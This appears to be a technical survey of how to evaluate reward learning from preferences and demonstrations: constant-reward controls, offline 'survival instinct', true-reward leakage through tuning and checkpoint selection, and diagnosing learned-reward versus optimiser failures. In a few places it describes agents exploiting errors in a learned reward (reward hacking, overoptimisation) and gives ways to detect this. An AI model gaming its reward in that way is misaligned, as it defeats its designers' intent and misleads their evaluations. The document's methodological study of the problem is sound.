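In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded behaviour and never acts in the environment during training. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023) proposes learning the reward from recordings too. The teacher compares recorded clips, and an offline algorithm trains the agent on the reward learned from those preferences.

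Before testing their method, the researchers checked whether agents need an informative reward to do well on the usual benchmarks. They took 17 tasks from D4RL, a popular collection of offline datasets, and replaced every recorded reward with either zero or the dataset's average reward. They then trained agents with advantage-weighted regression (AWR), with three runs per condition. The table gives the true returns for seven of the tasks. Words such as "medium" and "expert" describe the skill of the agents that produced the data.

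| Task and data | True reward | Average reward | Zero reward | Random policy | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 1,152 | 1,193 | 964 | 18 | 0% |
| Hopper, expert | 572 | 617 | 428 | 18 | 0% |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 4,096 | 3,984 | 3,898 | −286 | 2.5% |
| HalfCheetah, random | 11 | −49 | −48 | −286 | 20.0% |
| Traffic merging, random | 160 | 85 | 86 | 117 | 57.7% |
| Medium maze | 135 | 31 | 35 | 45 | 86.3% |
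| Small maze | 104 | 57 | 55 | 50 | 87.3% |

The last column shows how much is lost without the true reward. If $R_{\max}$ and $R_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest returns among the three controls, the loss is

$$\frac{\max(0,\;R_{\text{true}}-R_{\max})}{R_{\text{true}}-R_{\min}}.$$

It was below 5% on ten of the 17 tasks, and zero on six of those. A preference-learning method could score well on any of these ten tasks even if its learned reward were useless.

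The formula for AWR explains part of this. The algorithm fits the policy to the recorded actions, but gives each action the weight

$$w(s,a)=\exp\!\Big(\frac{R(s,a)-V(s)}{\beta}\Big),$$

where $R(s,a)$ is the return that followed the action in the recording, $V(s)$ is the expected return from that state, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the algorithm favours better actions. If all rewards are zero, so are $R$ and $V$. Every action then has a weight of 1, and AWR simply copies the data. With an expert's recordings, copying is enough. A constant reward other than zero gives the same result when all episodes have the same length, but when lengths vary it lets the leak through episode endings back in.

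Shin and colleagues kept the tasks with a loss of more than 20% for their main experiments: the two mazes, traffic merging, HalfCheetah with random data, and a kitchen task in which a robot arm operates appliances and cabinets. The last two are doubtful choices. HalfCheetah is right on the threshold, and the kitchen task's printed returns are 0.3 with both the true reward and the zero reward, so its listed loss of 25% must depend on decimals the table omits. The case for the mazes is much stronger because their recordings show an agent travelling to randomly chosen places, so copying them doesn't lead to any particular goal.

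A task can pass this test with one algorithm and fail with another. On HalfCheetah with medium-replay data, which mixes the behaviour of several policies, AWR's score fell by 4.6% without the true reward, while CQL's fell from 5,603 to 1,145. On the medium maze, the algorithm BEAR scored below the random policy even with the true reward. Experimenters therefore have to run the controls with the same algorithm they use to learn from the feedback.

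For these other algorithms, the paper divides the loss by the size of the true-reward agent's return, which can be misleading. On HalfCheetah with random data, BEAR scored 0.8 with the true reward and −0.5 with zero rewards, which the paper lists as a 160% loss. A random policy scores −286, so the first formula would give a loss below 1%.

On Hopper with medium data, an agent trained on a constant reward scored 104, on a scale where the random policy is 0 and the true-reward agent is 100. Agents trained from preferences scored 89 to 94 across five ways of choosing queries, which would look like successful preference learning without that control. On the medium maze, the best method scored 86 after 15 preferences, while both constant-reward agents scored below zero, so the preferences clearly taught the agent.

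Shin and colleagues also taught agents different goals from the same recordings, which is a good control in itself. They recorded 1,000 random 200-step CartPole episodes and used preferences to train one agent to balance the pole, one to spin it clockwise and one to spin it counter-clockwise. Clockwise spinning rose from 71 steps per episode in the recordings to 128, counter-clockwise spinning from 72 to 190, and balancing from 23 to 111. The recordings can't explain why two agents learned to spin the pole in opposite directions, since both trained on the same ones. This design also works on tasks without a benchmark reward, as long as the experimenter can count the behaviour.

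In a small study with six people, the controls support a similar conclusion. Agents trained on 15 of one person's preferences about the medium maze averaged 106 to 120, depending on how the program chose the queries. The true-reward agent scored 135 and the constant-reward agents about 31 and 35.

### The survival instinct in offline learning

Some control agents do much better than the data they learn from, which copying an expert can't explain, though it does explain high scores on expert data. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) investigated this in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* by training about 16,000 agents with five offline algorithms. They used zero rewards, random rewards between 0 and 1, and the true reward with its sign reversed. (This Li is not the author of the 2026 study of label errors.)

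The table gives their results for one algorithm, ATAC, averaged over ten runs. D4RL's normalised scores put an expert at about 100.

| Task and data | Imitation | True reward | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Walker2d, medium | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| Walker2d, expert | 108.3 | 110.2 | 108.0 | 107.1 | 107.8 |
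| Hopper, medium-replay | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |

On Hopper with medium data, all three wrong rewards produced better agents than the true reward did. The agent penalized for hopping forward still learned to hop forward.

An offline agent can't try actions that are missing from the recordings, so as a precaution, offline algorithms give such actions a low value, as if they would turn out badly. This is called pessimism. A recorded action also gets a low value if it leads to a state where the recordings stop. The agent therefore learns to stay among recorded situations for as long as possible, whatever its reward.

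The effect on the true return depends on the recordings. A Hopper episode ends when the robot falls, so the long recordings show a robot that stayed up. In the medium data, a recording's score is almost proportional to its length. An agent that avoids running out of recorded situations therefore avoids falling and scores well. The zero-reward agent stayed up for 999.7 of 1,000 steps on average. The imitating agent lasted only 541, because it also copied the mistakes that led to falls.

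Li and colleagues express this as an optimisation with a constraint. If $\tilde r$ is the wrong reward, and $c(s,a)$ is 1 for a state and action missing from the data and 0 otherwise, a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves

$$\max_\pi\; J_{\tilde r}(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le 0.$$

If every policy that satisfies the constraint has a high true return, it doesn't matter which of them $\tilde r$ selects. The proof assumes that the data cover what the best policy would do, and it ignores the practical difficulty of finding a policy that stays within the data.

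The theory also predicts where wrong rewards should fail. With medium-replay data, an agent can stay within the recordings in many ways, some of them poor, and there the true reward made a large difference. HalfCheetah episodes always last 1,000 steps, so a recording's length is unrelated to its quality. Wrong rewards did no better than imitation on most HalfCheetah datasets, and did much worse on the medium-expert data. Results also depend on the algorithm. CQL scored 81.4 on Walker2d with medium data and the true reward, but only 2.0 when all rewards were set to zero.

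The effect also appeared in robot-arm tasks from Meta-World, another common benchmark. ATAC inserted a peg in 82% of attempts with the true reward and 92% with the negated one, compared with 58% for imitation. However, Li and colleagues changed these tasks so that an episode ended on success, and they treated success as a state the agent could stay in forever. In the original tasks every recording lasts 500 steps, and Li and colleagues note that such data generally lack this bias.

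A control can easily differ from the reference in more than its reward. For the wrong-reward agents, the researchers removed the final step of every fall from the Hopper and Walker2d data, because otherwise falling would have counted as staying within the recordings. They then ran the true reward on the same trimmed data to check the effect. Trimming made little difference for ATAC on Hopper's medium data. For another algorithm, IQL, on Walker2d's medium data, it lowered the true-reward score from 78.4 to 39.3, while the zero-reward agent scored 62.8. Comparing the zero-reward agent with the untrimmed reference would have made the true reward look useful, although the agent scored higher with zero reward when both were trained on the trimmed data.

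For each dataset and each wrong reward, Li and colleagues tried up to four settings of most algorithms and kept the one with the best true score. Without this selection, the control agents trained on the wrong rewards might have scored worse. For a fair comparison, the controls should be tuned exactly as the feedback-trained agent is.

### Choosing a control and using it

Li and colleagues recommend training on wrong rewards as a routine check, and suggest a measure of how far the data favour good behaviour:

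$$\text{bias}=\frac{J^*}{\max\big(J^*-\min(J_{\text{zero}},J_{\text{random}},J_{\text{negated}}),\,0\big)}.$$

Here $J^*$ is an estimate of the best possible return, and the other terms are the true returns of agents trained on the three wrong rewards. With $J^*$ set to 100, ATAC's scores give about 12 for Hopper's medium data and 1.9 for its medium-replay data. A value of 1 would mean the worst of the three agents had a true return of zero.

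This measure describes the dataset, so it uses the lowest-scoring control. To judge a feedback-trained agent, an experimenter needs the highest-scoring control, which Shin and colleagues use in their formula. On Hopper's medium-replay data, for example, a feedback-trained agent that scored 75 would be far above the negated-reward control at 48 but slightly below the random-reward control at 77. Only the comparison with the random-reward control would show that the feedback may have added nothing.

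Papers from 2025 and 2026 use such controls unevenly. *PAWS* includes behavioural cloning, the imitation control, while *LEMUR* uses a random policy, which is a much weaker check. Runs with zero or negated rewards don't seem to be standard in these comparisons, although they need only computing time and no labels.

A control also changes the arithmetic of a normalised score. Suppose that on some task the random policy scores 0, the zero-reward control 80, the feedback-trained agent 90 and the true-reward agent 100. The usual rescaled score is 0.9. But an agent with no information about the task already gets 80, so the feedback can account for at most part of the remaining 20 points. The share of the gap that it closed is

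$$G=\frac{R_{\text{feedback}}-R_{\text{control}}}{R_{\text{true}}-R_{\text{control}}}=\frac{90-80}{100-80}=0.5.$$

HalfCheetah with random data is almost exactly this case. Shin and colleagues' zero-reward agent has a rescaled score of 80. Their weakest preference-trained agent there scored 84 and closed only 22% of the gap, while an agent trained on randomly chosen queries scored 96 and closed 81%. These last two scores look fairly close, but they reflect very different amounts of learning from feedback.

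$G$ is also less certain than the rescaled score because it divides by a smaller number. If the three agents' mean returns in the invented example each have a standard error of 2 points, the standard error is about 0.03 for the rescaled score of 0.9 and about 0.12 for $G$. The control therefore needs as many runs as the agent it is compared with. A $G$ of 0.5 also doesn't mean that the feedback could teach only half the task, since the same labels might have taught all of it to an agent that got no help from the data. The experiment can't show this because the control leaves so little room for improvement.

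### When a feedback-trained agent beats the true-reward agent

An agent trained from feedback can outscore one trained on the true reward, so treating the true-reward agent as a ceiling, as researchers often do because it trains on the quantity they measure, needs care. On simulated robots, the agents that Christiano and colleagues trained with 1,400 synthetic labels did slightly better than the true-reward agent. The labels came from the true reward, so they can't have contained any information that the reward lacked.

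Christiano and colleagues suggested that the learned reward was perhaps better shaped. Reward shaping means adding rewards along the way that make a task easier to learn. A player who scores only by reaching the end of a maze gets no guidance until the first success, but a small reward for each step in the right direction helps from the start. One kind of shaping never changes which policy is best. It replaces the reward with

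$$r'(s,a,s')=r(s,a)+\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s),$$

where $\Phi$ is any function that rates how promising a state is. Over a whole episode the added terms cancel except at the two ends. A learned reward can have a similar effect by accident. The fitting procedure gives credit to any behaviour that high reward typically follows, so the agent may get its reward earlier than the true formula would provide it.

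Shaping is one of several possible causes. The true-reward agent may have been badly tuned or used an algorithm that doesn't suit the task. Christiano and colleagues used settings known to work for ordinary reinforcement learning, but they adjusted the bonus for varied actions on the robot tasks and rescaled the learned reward. Giving the true-reward agent the same bonus and rescaling would show whether either explains the difference.

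The results of Shin and colleagues show how much a weak reference can inflate a score. On HalfCheetah with expert data, one preference-trained agent scored 176 on a scale where the true-reward agent is 100. Its raw score was about 1,040, while BEAR scored 11,329 using the true reward. On the kitchen task, their best score was 159, or roughly 0.5 in raw terms, while BEAR and CQL both reached 0.8 with the true reward. The 159 also depends on how the three runs are averaged. When they used an average that gives less weight to extremes, it fell to 103, and a rival method rose from 105 to 139.

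Feedback can also help an agent find behaviour that it wouldn't have discovered by itself. In the racing game Enduro, an agent that acts at random rarely passes another car, so Christiano and colleagues' true-reward agent had little to learn from. Synthetic labels didn't solve this, because they were based on the same score. People tended to prefer any progress towards passing a car, and the agent trained on their labels outscored the true-reward agent. It did about as well as DQN, a different algorithm that learns from the game score, so the true reward was enough to reach that level with another algorithm. The human labels made up for poor exploration, at least in the single run that the researchers reported.

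An experimenter can separate these causes with a few more runs. If the true-reward agent catches up when it trains for longer, the feedback sped up learning but didn't improve the final behaviour. If it catches up after a search for better settings, the reference was poorly tuned. To test for exploration, the experimenter can record all of the feedback-trained agent's experience and train a new agent on it with the true reward. If the new agent does as well as the feedback-trained one, the original true-reward agent lacked that experience. Offline benchmarks avoid this last problem because both agents learn from the same recordings.

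The experimenter can test for shaping directly by freezing the learned reward and training some new agents on it and others on the true reward, with the same algorithm, settings and starting data. An advantage that remains across many seeds must come from the reward itself.

### When feedback corrects a faulty reward

Some methods start with a partly wrong reward formula written by the designer and use the teacher's feedback to correct it, as in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*. Another example is ITERS, a 2023 method from Gajcin and colleagues, in which the user gives feedback on whole trajectories and the program adds it as a shaping signal in the next round of training.

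A zero-reward control is too weak for a method that uses feedback to correct a faulty reward formula, because the formula may already contain most of what the agent needs. The experiment needs a second reference agent, trained on the faulty reward alone and scored on the true one. Suppose the random policy scores 0, this second reference agent 60, the corrected agent 70 and the true-reward agent 100. The corrected agent has 70% of the true-reward agent's return, but the feedback closed only a quarter of the 40-point gap between the faulty-reward and true-reward agents.

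The faulty-reward agent may also score below the random policy if the formula rewards something harmful. Almost any change to the reward would then look like an improvement, even one that merely weakens the formula. To test for this, a further control agent can keep the faulty reward and every round of retraining but receive random answers in place of the user's feedback. If this agent recovers as much true return as the corrected one, the improvement didn't come from the user's judgments.

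## Choosing hyperparameters and checkpoints without the true reward

An agent can benefit from the true reward without ever receiving it if its designer uses true return to make choices about training. The designer has to choose the hyperparameters (settings that training doesn't adjust, such as the learning rate, the clip length and the schedule of queries to the teacher), when to stop training, and which checkpoint (saved copy of the policy) to keep. Making these choices by true return passes information about the reward to the finished agent, even if the environment hides the reward completely.

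In *B-Pref*, Lee and colleagues optimised all of every algorithm's hyperparameters separately for each environment. They also used true return to compare three query schedules: the same number of queries in every session, twice as many at first and then fewer, and half as many at first and then more. The two uneven schedules brought no big gain in most environments. But choosing a schedule for each task from such a comparison would mean tuning on the true reward, which someone teaching a robot a task with no reward formula couldn't do.

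### How tuning compares with the feedback budget

Suppose the feedback budget is 500 comparisons, each between two 50-step clips, so the teacher sees 50,000 steps of behaviour. If the designer tries 25 hyperparameter settings and scores each one over ten 1,000-step episodes, the scoring uses the exact reward for 250,000 steps, five times as many as the teacher saw.

Tuning also uses labels. The agent behaves differently under different settings, so each of the 25 runs produces its own clips, which need their own labels. At 500 labels per run, the search takes 12,500, but the paper would normally report a budget of 500. A simulated teacher can supply the rest without human effort, whereas a person labeling one clip pair every four seconds would need about 14 hours for the full search.

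Tuning by choosing among 25 settings conveys at most $\log_2 25\approx 4.6$ bits of information, while 500 two-way answers can convey up to 500 bits. Tuning therefore can't teach an agent to do a backflip. But if some settings produce a backflip and others leave the robot lying on the floor, 4.6 bits are enough to pick out a run that worked.

### The bias from reporting the best checkpoint

Choosing by true return also distorts the measurement. Suppose a run has ten checkpoints that are all equally good, with an expected true return of 500, and the experimenter measures each with a standard error of 30 points. The highest of the ten measurements will be about 546 on average, so reporting it overstates the agent by about 46 points. In general, for $n$ equally good checkpoints with independent, normally distributed errors,

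$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_i \hat R_i\big]=R+c_n s,$$

where $R$ is their common true return, $\hat R_i$ is the measured return of checkpoint $i$, $s$ is the standard error, and $c_n$ is the expected maximum of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0.56 for two checkpoints, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred.

The experimenter can correct this by running the chosen checkpoint for fresh episodes and reporting only those. In the example, their mean would be 500 on average. But the choice itself still used the withheld reward, which matters when the checkpoints really differ. Suppose their expected returns have a standard deviation of 40 points and the standard error is still 30. The measured returns then have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{40^2+30^2}=50$, and the best of ten is on average 77 points above the checkpoints' mean. Its expected true advantage is only $77\times 40^2/50^2\approx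 49$ points. Fresh episodes remove the other 28. The 49 points are a real improvement, but a user who had no reward and picked a checkpoint at random wouldn't get them.

### Proxies for the reward in imitation learning

Agents that learn from demonstrations raise the same problem, since they aren't supposed to have a reward either. In *Hyperparameter Selection for Imitation Learning*, Hussenot, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2021) tested ways of choosing hyperparameters without a reward by training more than 10,000 agents on nine tasks. Five involved simulated walking and running robots, and the other four involved a simulated hand turning a pen, moving an object, opening a door or hammering a nail.

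They used three algorithms: behavioural cloning, an adversarial method similar to the corrected version of GAIL by Kostrikov and colleagues, and PWIL, which rewards the agent for keeping its states and actions close to the expert's. For each algorithm and task, they trained 500 agents, drawing 100 random settings with each of five seeds. They evaluated every agent 20 times during training, mostly with 50 episodes each time.

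The researchers then simulated 100 practitioners for each proxy for the reward. Each practitioner received 25 of the 100 settings at random, chose the agent that looked best by the proxy, and only then learned its true return. In one version practitioners chose only among fully trained agents, and in another they could also choose earlier checkpoints. Choosing by true return in the second version requires the rewards from $25\times20\times50=25{,}000$ episodes.

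With that much help, every algorithm matched or beat the expert on almost all the tasks. On the pen task, behavioural cloning did significantly better than the expert it was copying. Hussenot and colleagues argue that it shouldn't, and attribute the result to the selection. Their explanation is plausible, because if 500 candidates were equally good, the highest of their measured scores would be about three standard errors too high.

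The table gives the results for the proxies. The paper plots the losses relative to selection on the true reward as bars and gives few numbers.

| Proxy | What it measures | How well it chose |
|---|---|---|
| State divergence | Distance between the states the agent visits and those in the demonstrations | Best for all three algorithms |
| Action error | Difference between the agent's and the expert's actions in the demonstrated states | Worse, but at least 75% of the expert's return for some algorithms on some tasks |
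| Random network distillation | How familiar the agent's states are to a network trained on the demonstrations | Good on the walking and running robots, poor on the hand tasks |
| Learned return | Total learned reward per episode | Usually worse than action error |

Choosing both the algorithm and its settings by state divergence produced agents that earned about as much reward as the demonstrator on both groups of tasks. On the hand tasks, all three algorithms did much worse with settings chosen by proxies than by true return. Hussenot and colleagues conclude that the usual practice of tuning on the true reward can greatly overestimate how well an algorithm will work when no reward exists.

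Action error did worse because it is measured only in states that the expert visited, so it doesn't reflect what happens after the agent makes a mistake and reaches other states. It also ranked behavioural cloning above the other algorithms even where cloning was not the best, probably because cloning minimises exactly this error.

Learned returns from different times or runs aren't comparable, because the adversarial method's reward keeps changing during training. The search also included three formulas for that reward. One of them, $\log D$, is never positive, and another, $-\log(1-D)$, is never negative, so picking the highest learned return would favour $-\log(1-D)$ over $\log D$ whatever the agents did.

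A practitioner can also tune on other tasks that have a known reward and carry the settings over. Tuning on more tasks gave better results, but even tuning on all the other tasks in the group did worse than choosing by state divergence on the task itself. Settings carried over worst to the hardest task in each group, and those for behavioural cloning carried over better than those for the other two algorithms. The best time to stop training carried over so poorly that not stopping early was nearly always better.

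Hussenot and colleagues recommend choosing hyperparameters under the same restrictions that the algorithm will face in use, and they prefer state divergence as the proxy. They found little difference between proxies computed on training demonstrations and on held-out ones, so they suggest using all the demonstrations for training. They also want papers to report an algorithm's sensitivity to its hyperparameters and how well those hyperparameters transfer, as well as its best performance. Their evidence comes from tasks with good demonstrators and fully visible states. State divergence also requires a meaningful distance between states, which is harder to define for camera images than for joint angles.

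### How hiding the reward changes a ranking

Some papers compare methods both with and without using the true reward to select checkpoints. Boborzi, Straehle and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by State-Only Distribution Matching*, trained agents on recordings that show the expert's states but not its actions. They first compared the methods using checkpoints chosen by a measure available during training, such as the policy's loss or an estimated distance from the expert's behaviour. They then repeated the comparison using each method's checkpoint with the best true return.

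When checkpoints were selected without the true reward, the returns of the two adversarial methods, OPOLO and f-IRL, varied widely. The paper's method matched or beat the other methods in all but three combinations of task and number of demonstrations. It was still competitive when checkpoints were selected by reward, but its main advantage was that its loss could be used to pick a good checkpoint. Each method had its own selection measure, so the comparison without the true reward tests the method and the measure together. The paper used only three training runs per method.

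*Expert Proximity as Surrogate Rewards for Single Demonstration Imitation Learning* (Chiang, Lan and colleagues, 2024) reports how much performance is lost when selection is done without the true reward. Its method, TDIL, learns from one demonstration. It trains a network to predict whether one state can follow another in a single step, and rewards the agent for reaching states one step away from those the expert visited.

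This learned reward's total was a poor guide to which checkpoint to keep. On three of five simulated robots, it rose and then fell during training, while the true return did not. This probably happened because the network became more accurate and gave lower scores. The researchers therefore divided the agent's total by the expert's total under the same network. If the agent's total falls from 800 to 600 while the expert's falls from 1,000 to 650, the ratio rises from 0.80 to 0.92, which correctly indicates progress.

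The TDIL checkpoints chosen by this ratio had true returns only 2% to 4% below that of the best TDIL checkpoint. The gap was often much larger for the rival methods. The table shows the results for Walker2d, a two-legged robot. The values in the last column are approximate because they are products of averages.

| Method | Return with reward-based selection | Loss with blind selection | Approximate blind return |
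|---|---|---|---|
| TDIL | 6,334 | 3% | 6,100 |
| f-IRL | 4,746 | 92% | 380 |
| PWIL | 3,391 | 45% | 1,900 |
| CFIL | 2,402 | 50% | 1,200 |
| Behavioural cloning | 299 | 45% | 160 |

Among the three main rivals, f-IRL ranks first when selection uses the true reward and last when it doesn't. A user who chose f-IRL from a typical results table, which relies on the true reward for selection, would probably have ended up with a robot that could hardly walk.

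The test relied partly on the true reward. For each rival, Chiang and colleagues reported either the final checkpoint or the one its proxy selected, whichever had the higher return. Making that choice requires the true reward, so the rivals' real losses could be larger than reported. TDIL also had help from the true reward, because it combines two rewards and the researchers set their relative weight by a grid search reported in true returns. The exact weight mattered little, since every value they tried from 0.1 to 0.9 gave expert-level results.

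### Ranking robot checkpoints without running them

Comparing checkpoints on a real robot takes many attempts, even when success is easy to recognise. Testing ten checkpoints 30 times each requires 300 attempts per task. *RACE* (Kim, Nah and Lee, 2026) ranks the checkpoints of imitation-trained policies without running the robot, using the actions they predict on a fixed set of successful recordings.

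At each moment in a recording, the program compares the policy's proposed action with the recorded one. It sets a tolerance $\eta$ from how much successful actions differ in similar situations, so the tolerance is tight for placing an object and loose for moving through empty space. A deviation $\delta$ within the tolerance scores 1. A larger one scores

$$w=\exp\!\Big(-\Big(\frac{\delta}{\eta}-1\Big)\Big).$$

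The program combines the scores for different parts of the movement into one score $p_t$ for each step. It then multiplies these scores together as the recording goes on and averages the running product over time:

$$C_t=C_{t-1}\,p_t,\qquad C_0=1,\qquad S=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}C_t.$$

Suppose a recording has 100 steps and the policy scores 1 on every step except one, where it scores 0.2. If the bad step is number 51, the running product is 1 for the first 50 steps and 0.2 for the last 50, so $S=0.6$. If it is number 91, $S=0.92$. The product carries the low score forward because, after a serious error, the robot would no longer be where the recording shows it. However, dropping the object near the end lowers $S$ only slightly, even though the task still fails.

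Kim and colleagues tested RACE on eight simulated two-handed tasks, with ten training runs per task and 12 checkpoints per run. They measured each checkpoint's success rate over 200 attempts. The table gives the results when ten held-out demonstrations served as the recordings. The last column shows how far the chosen checkpoint's success rate fell below the best checkpoint's, as a share of the difference between the best and worst checkpoints' success rates.

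| Criterion | Ranked the best checkpoint first | Rank correlation with success | Success lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| RACE | 44% | 0.83 | 8% |
| Off-manifold norm | 25% | 0.60 | 15% |
| Validation loss | 31% | 0.52 | 24% |
| Validation action error | 0% | −0.22 | 50% |

Off-manifold norm measures how far an action lies outside the range of expert actions in similar states. Validation loss, the training objective computed on held-out data, ranked checkpoints well on six of the eight tasks, with rank correlations above 0.75, but tended to rank them backwards on the other two. A designer cannot tell from the loss alone which kind of task they are working on.

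Another experiment shows why average action error can fail to predict success. The researchers added noise to one trained policy, either evenly throughout the task or only at the delicate moment of aligning a lid with a box. The average error changed by about 2.5% in both cases. Evenly spread noise lowered success by 4 percentage points and the RACE score by 1%, while noise during the alignment lowered success by 40 points and the RACE score by 53%.

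RACE also agreed better with success than the other criteria in 1,800 attempts on real robots, but these tests used scoring settings specific to each task. In simulation, switching from task-specific to shared settings lowered the rank correlation from 0.80 to 0.69. If a designer needs measured success rates to find the task-specific settings, the selection is no longer blind, so 0.69 is the better guide to a new task. The paper's appendix also lists identical RACE results for two tasks when the recordings came from another policy, which is probably a clerical error.

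Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the score can't show whether a policy would recover from an error, and that it ranks checkpoints but doesn't estimate their success rates. They recommend using RACE to shortlist candidates before real trials.

### Which proxies work for preference learning

Most of these proxies need demonstrations, which an agent taught by preferences usually doesn't have. Clips that the teacher preferred are a poor substitute, since the better of two clips may still show a robot falling over. Even with good demonstrations, an agent that found a different way to do the task would score badly on state divergence or RACE. Three other proxies are available, but each fails in a different way.

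**Held-out label accuracy.** The designer sets aside some of the teacher's answers and checks how often the learned reward predicts them. This can help choose the size or learning rate of the reward network. It can't help choose between two policies trained on the same learned reward, because it measures only the reward's accuracy, which is the same for both. The held-out clips also come from earlier behaviour, so the reward may be less accurate on the final policy's behaviour. With a budget of 500 labels, holding out 50 uses a tenth of them, and at 80% accuracy the standard error is still almost 6 percentage points.

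**Learned return.** Using the learned return requires nothing extra, but it is comparable only between policies scored by the same frozen reward network, because each network has its own scale and zero point. TDIL divides by an expert's total, but this doesn't make rewards fitted to preferences comparable across networks, because adding a constant to every step's reward changes the ratio. If episodes have equal length, the designer could subtract a random policy's learned return from both totals before dividing, which cancels the constant and the scale. Even then, the policy with the highest learned return may be the one that best exploits the network's mistakes, which the next section examines.

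In **fresh human comparisons**, the teacher watches the finished candidates side by side and chooses between them. This comes closest to what the designer wants to know, and it can reveal a policy that earns learned reward by doing something absurd. But it takes about 96 comparisons to estimate, within 10 percentage points either way, how often people prefer one candidate to another. Short clips may also miss differences that show only over whole episodes. Hussenot and colleagues warn that selecting by biased human judgement can produce biased policies.

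New comparisons from a simulated teacher can leak the true reward into the choice of hyperparameters and checkpoints. For example, an error-free teacher that compares two complete episodes reveals which has the higher true return. The teacher used for selection should therefore have the same faults as the teacher used for training and compare clips of the same length, and its answers should count towards the feedback budget.

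### A protocol for tuning, freezing and scoring

No proxy is reliable everywhere, so experimenters should do most of their tuning on other tasks and state in advance how they will make the remaining choices.

1. Choose tuning tasks that resemble the test task and have known rewards. Tune every method on them with the same number of settings and training runs, including the clip length, the query schedule and any settings of the proxy itself.
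2. Freeze all the settings and write down the training length, the feedback budget, the seeds and the rule for choosing a checkpoint. The simplest rule is to keep the last one. A proxy is worth using if it beat that rule on the tuning tasks.
3. Train on the test task. A separate program records the true rewards in a file that nobody opens, and passes them only to the simulated teacher, if there is one.
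4. Choose a checkpoint for each run by the declared rule.
5. Open the true reward once, and score the chosen checkpoints on fresh episodes.
6. Use the recorded returns to find the checkpoint that reward-based selection would have chosen, score it on fresh episodes as well, and report both results.

Suppose method A has a normalised score of 0.62 with the declared rule and 0.81 with reward-based selection, and method B has 0.70 and 0.75. Method A can produce the better policy, but B is the better choice for someone who has no reward to select with. A better proxy could raise A's score by up to 0.19. This comparison covers only the choice of checkpoint. To include hyperparameters, the experimenter has to run a second search on the test task after recording the blind result.

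The rule to consult the true reward only once is the hardest to keep. If a researcher sees a disappointing score, changes a setting and trains again, the new score is no longer blind, even if nobody consulted the reward during the second run. The researcher should then report how many times this happened or move to a test task that nobody has used yet.

The protocol also depends on how similar the tasks are. Hussenot and colleagues found that settings transferred imperfectly even between simulated robots in the same group. A low blind score may therefore mean that the tuning tasks were badly chosen, and the score from a full search on the test task helps show whether they were.

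### When tuning on the true reward is reasonable

Tuning on the true reward is a sensible way to find out which of two algorithms can learn more from 500 labels when both have good settings. Without it, the better algorithm may lose because it got a bad learning rate, or because its settings came from a task that suited the other one. If settings were chosen using a proxy instead, the results would also depend on how good each algorithm's proxy was. Lee and colleagues wanted to compare algorithms and design choices under a fixed feedback budget, and separate tuning for each environment serves that purpose, but a user can't tell from the results what to expect on a task without a reward.

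The hyperparameter search has to be equally large for every method. Suppose all settings of two methods are equally good, and scores vary between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.10. The best of 100 runs will on average score about 0.10 higher than the best of ten, so the method with the larger search will appear better even though it isn't. Retraining the chosen settings with new seeds removes this advantage.

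## Finding out whether the learned reward or the optimiser is at fault

Suppose an agent trained from feedback reaches a true return of 400, while an agent trained on the true reward reaches 900 on the same task. The gap alone does not identify the cause. The learned reward may describe the task badly, in which case the agent needs better labels or a better reward network. Or the learned reward may describe the task well, but the optimiser (the reinforcement learning algorithm that trains the policy on it) may have failed to find a policy that earns much of it. The agent then needs longer training, other settings or more exploration.

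In *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment* (2026), Wang, Ou and colleagues give this confusion as their main objection to judging a learned reward by the return of an agent trained on it. A good reward can look poor because training was unstable or the hyperparameters were bad. They add that a flawed reward can look good when the agent exploits its errors to earn a high return. This mainly misleads people who look only at the learned return. Exploiting an error rarely raises the true return, so an experimenter who records both returns has a good chance of catching it.

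### Scoring both agents with the learned reward

The experimenter can often tell whether the learned reward or the optimiser is at fault by running both agents again and adding up the learned reward as well as the true one. The table shows two possible results.

| Agent | True return | Learned return, case 1 | Learned return, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained from feedback | 400 | 12 | 5 |
| Trained on the true reward | 900 | 8 | 8 |

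In case 1, the learned reward gives the worse policy the higher score, so the reward is at fault. The optimiser found what the reward asked for, and a stronger optimiser might do even more harm. In case 2, the learned reward gives the better policy the higher score, but the optimiser never found that policy or anything as good. Writing $\pi_f$ for the policy trained from feedback and $\pi_t$ for the one trained on the true reward, the test is the sign of

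$$\Delta = J_{\hat r}(\pi_t)-J_{\hat r}(\pi_f).$$

A negative $\Delta$ points to the reward and a positive one to the optimiser.

The comparison is valid only if the same frozen reward network scores both agents over episodes of equal length, because the learned reward's scale and zero point are arbitrary. It also needs several runs of each agent, since a difference as small as 12 versus 11 could be noise. The reward keeps changing while labels arrive, so an agent may have had little time to adapt to the final version. Training it further on the frozen reward before scoring it rules this out as the reason for a low score.

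Case 2 doesn't rule out a fault in the learned reward. A third policy might have a learned return of 15 and a true return of 100, and a better optimiser would find it. To check, the experimenter can copy the true-reward agent and continue training the copy on the learned reward. If the copy's true return stays near 900, the learned reward at least preserves good behaviour once the agent has reached it. If the true return falls sharply while the learned return rises, the learned reward is faulty too.

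In case 1, the learned reward is certainly wrong, but the original cause may be poor exploration. If the agent never found good behaviour, the teacher never compared clips of it, and the reward network had no data on its value. This probably happened in DERAIL's Branching task, where random behaviour almost never succeeds. More labels on the same kind of clips wouldn't help such an agent.

### Plotting both returns over training

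Plotting the learned and true return of saved checkpoints against training steps shows when an agent went wrong, which a comparison at the end of training doesn't. Here too, one frozen reward network should compute the learned return for every checkpoint. If both curves are flat, the optimiser is making no progress. If the learned return keeps rising while the true return stalls or falls, the agent is overoptimising.

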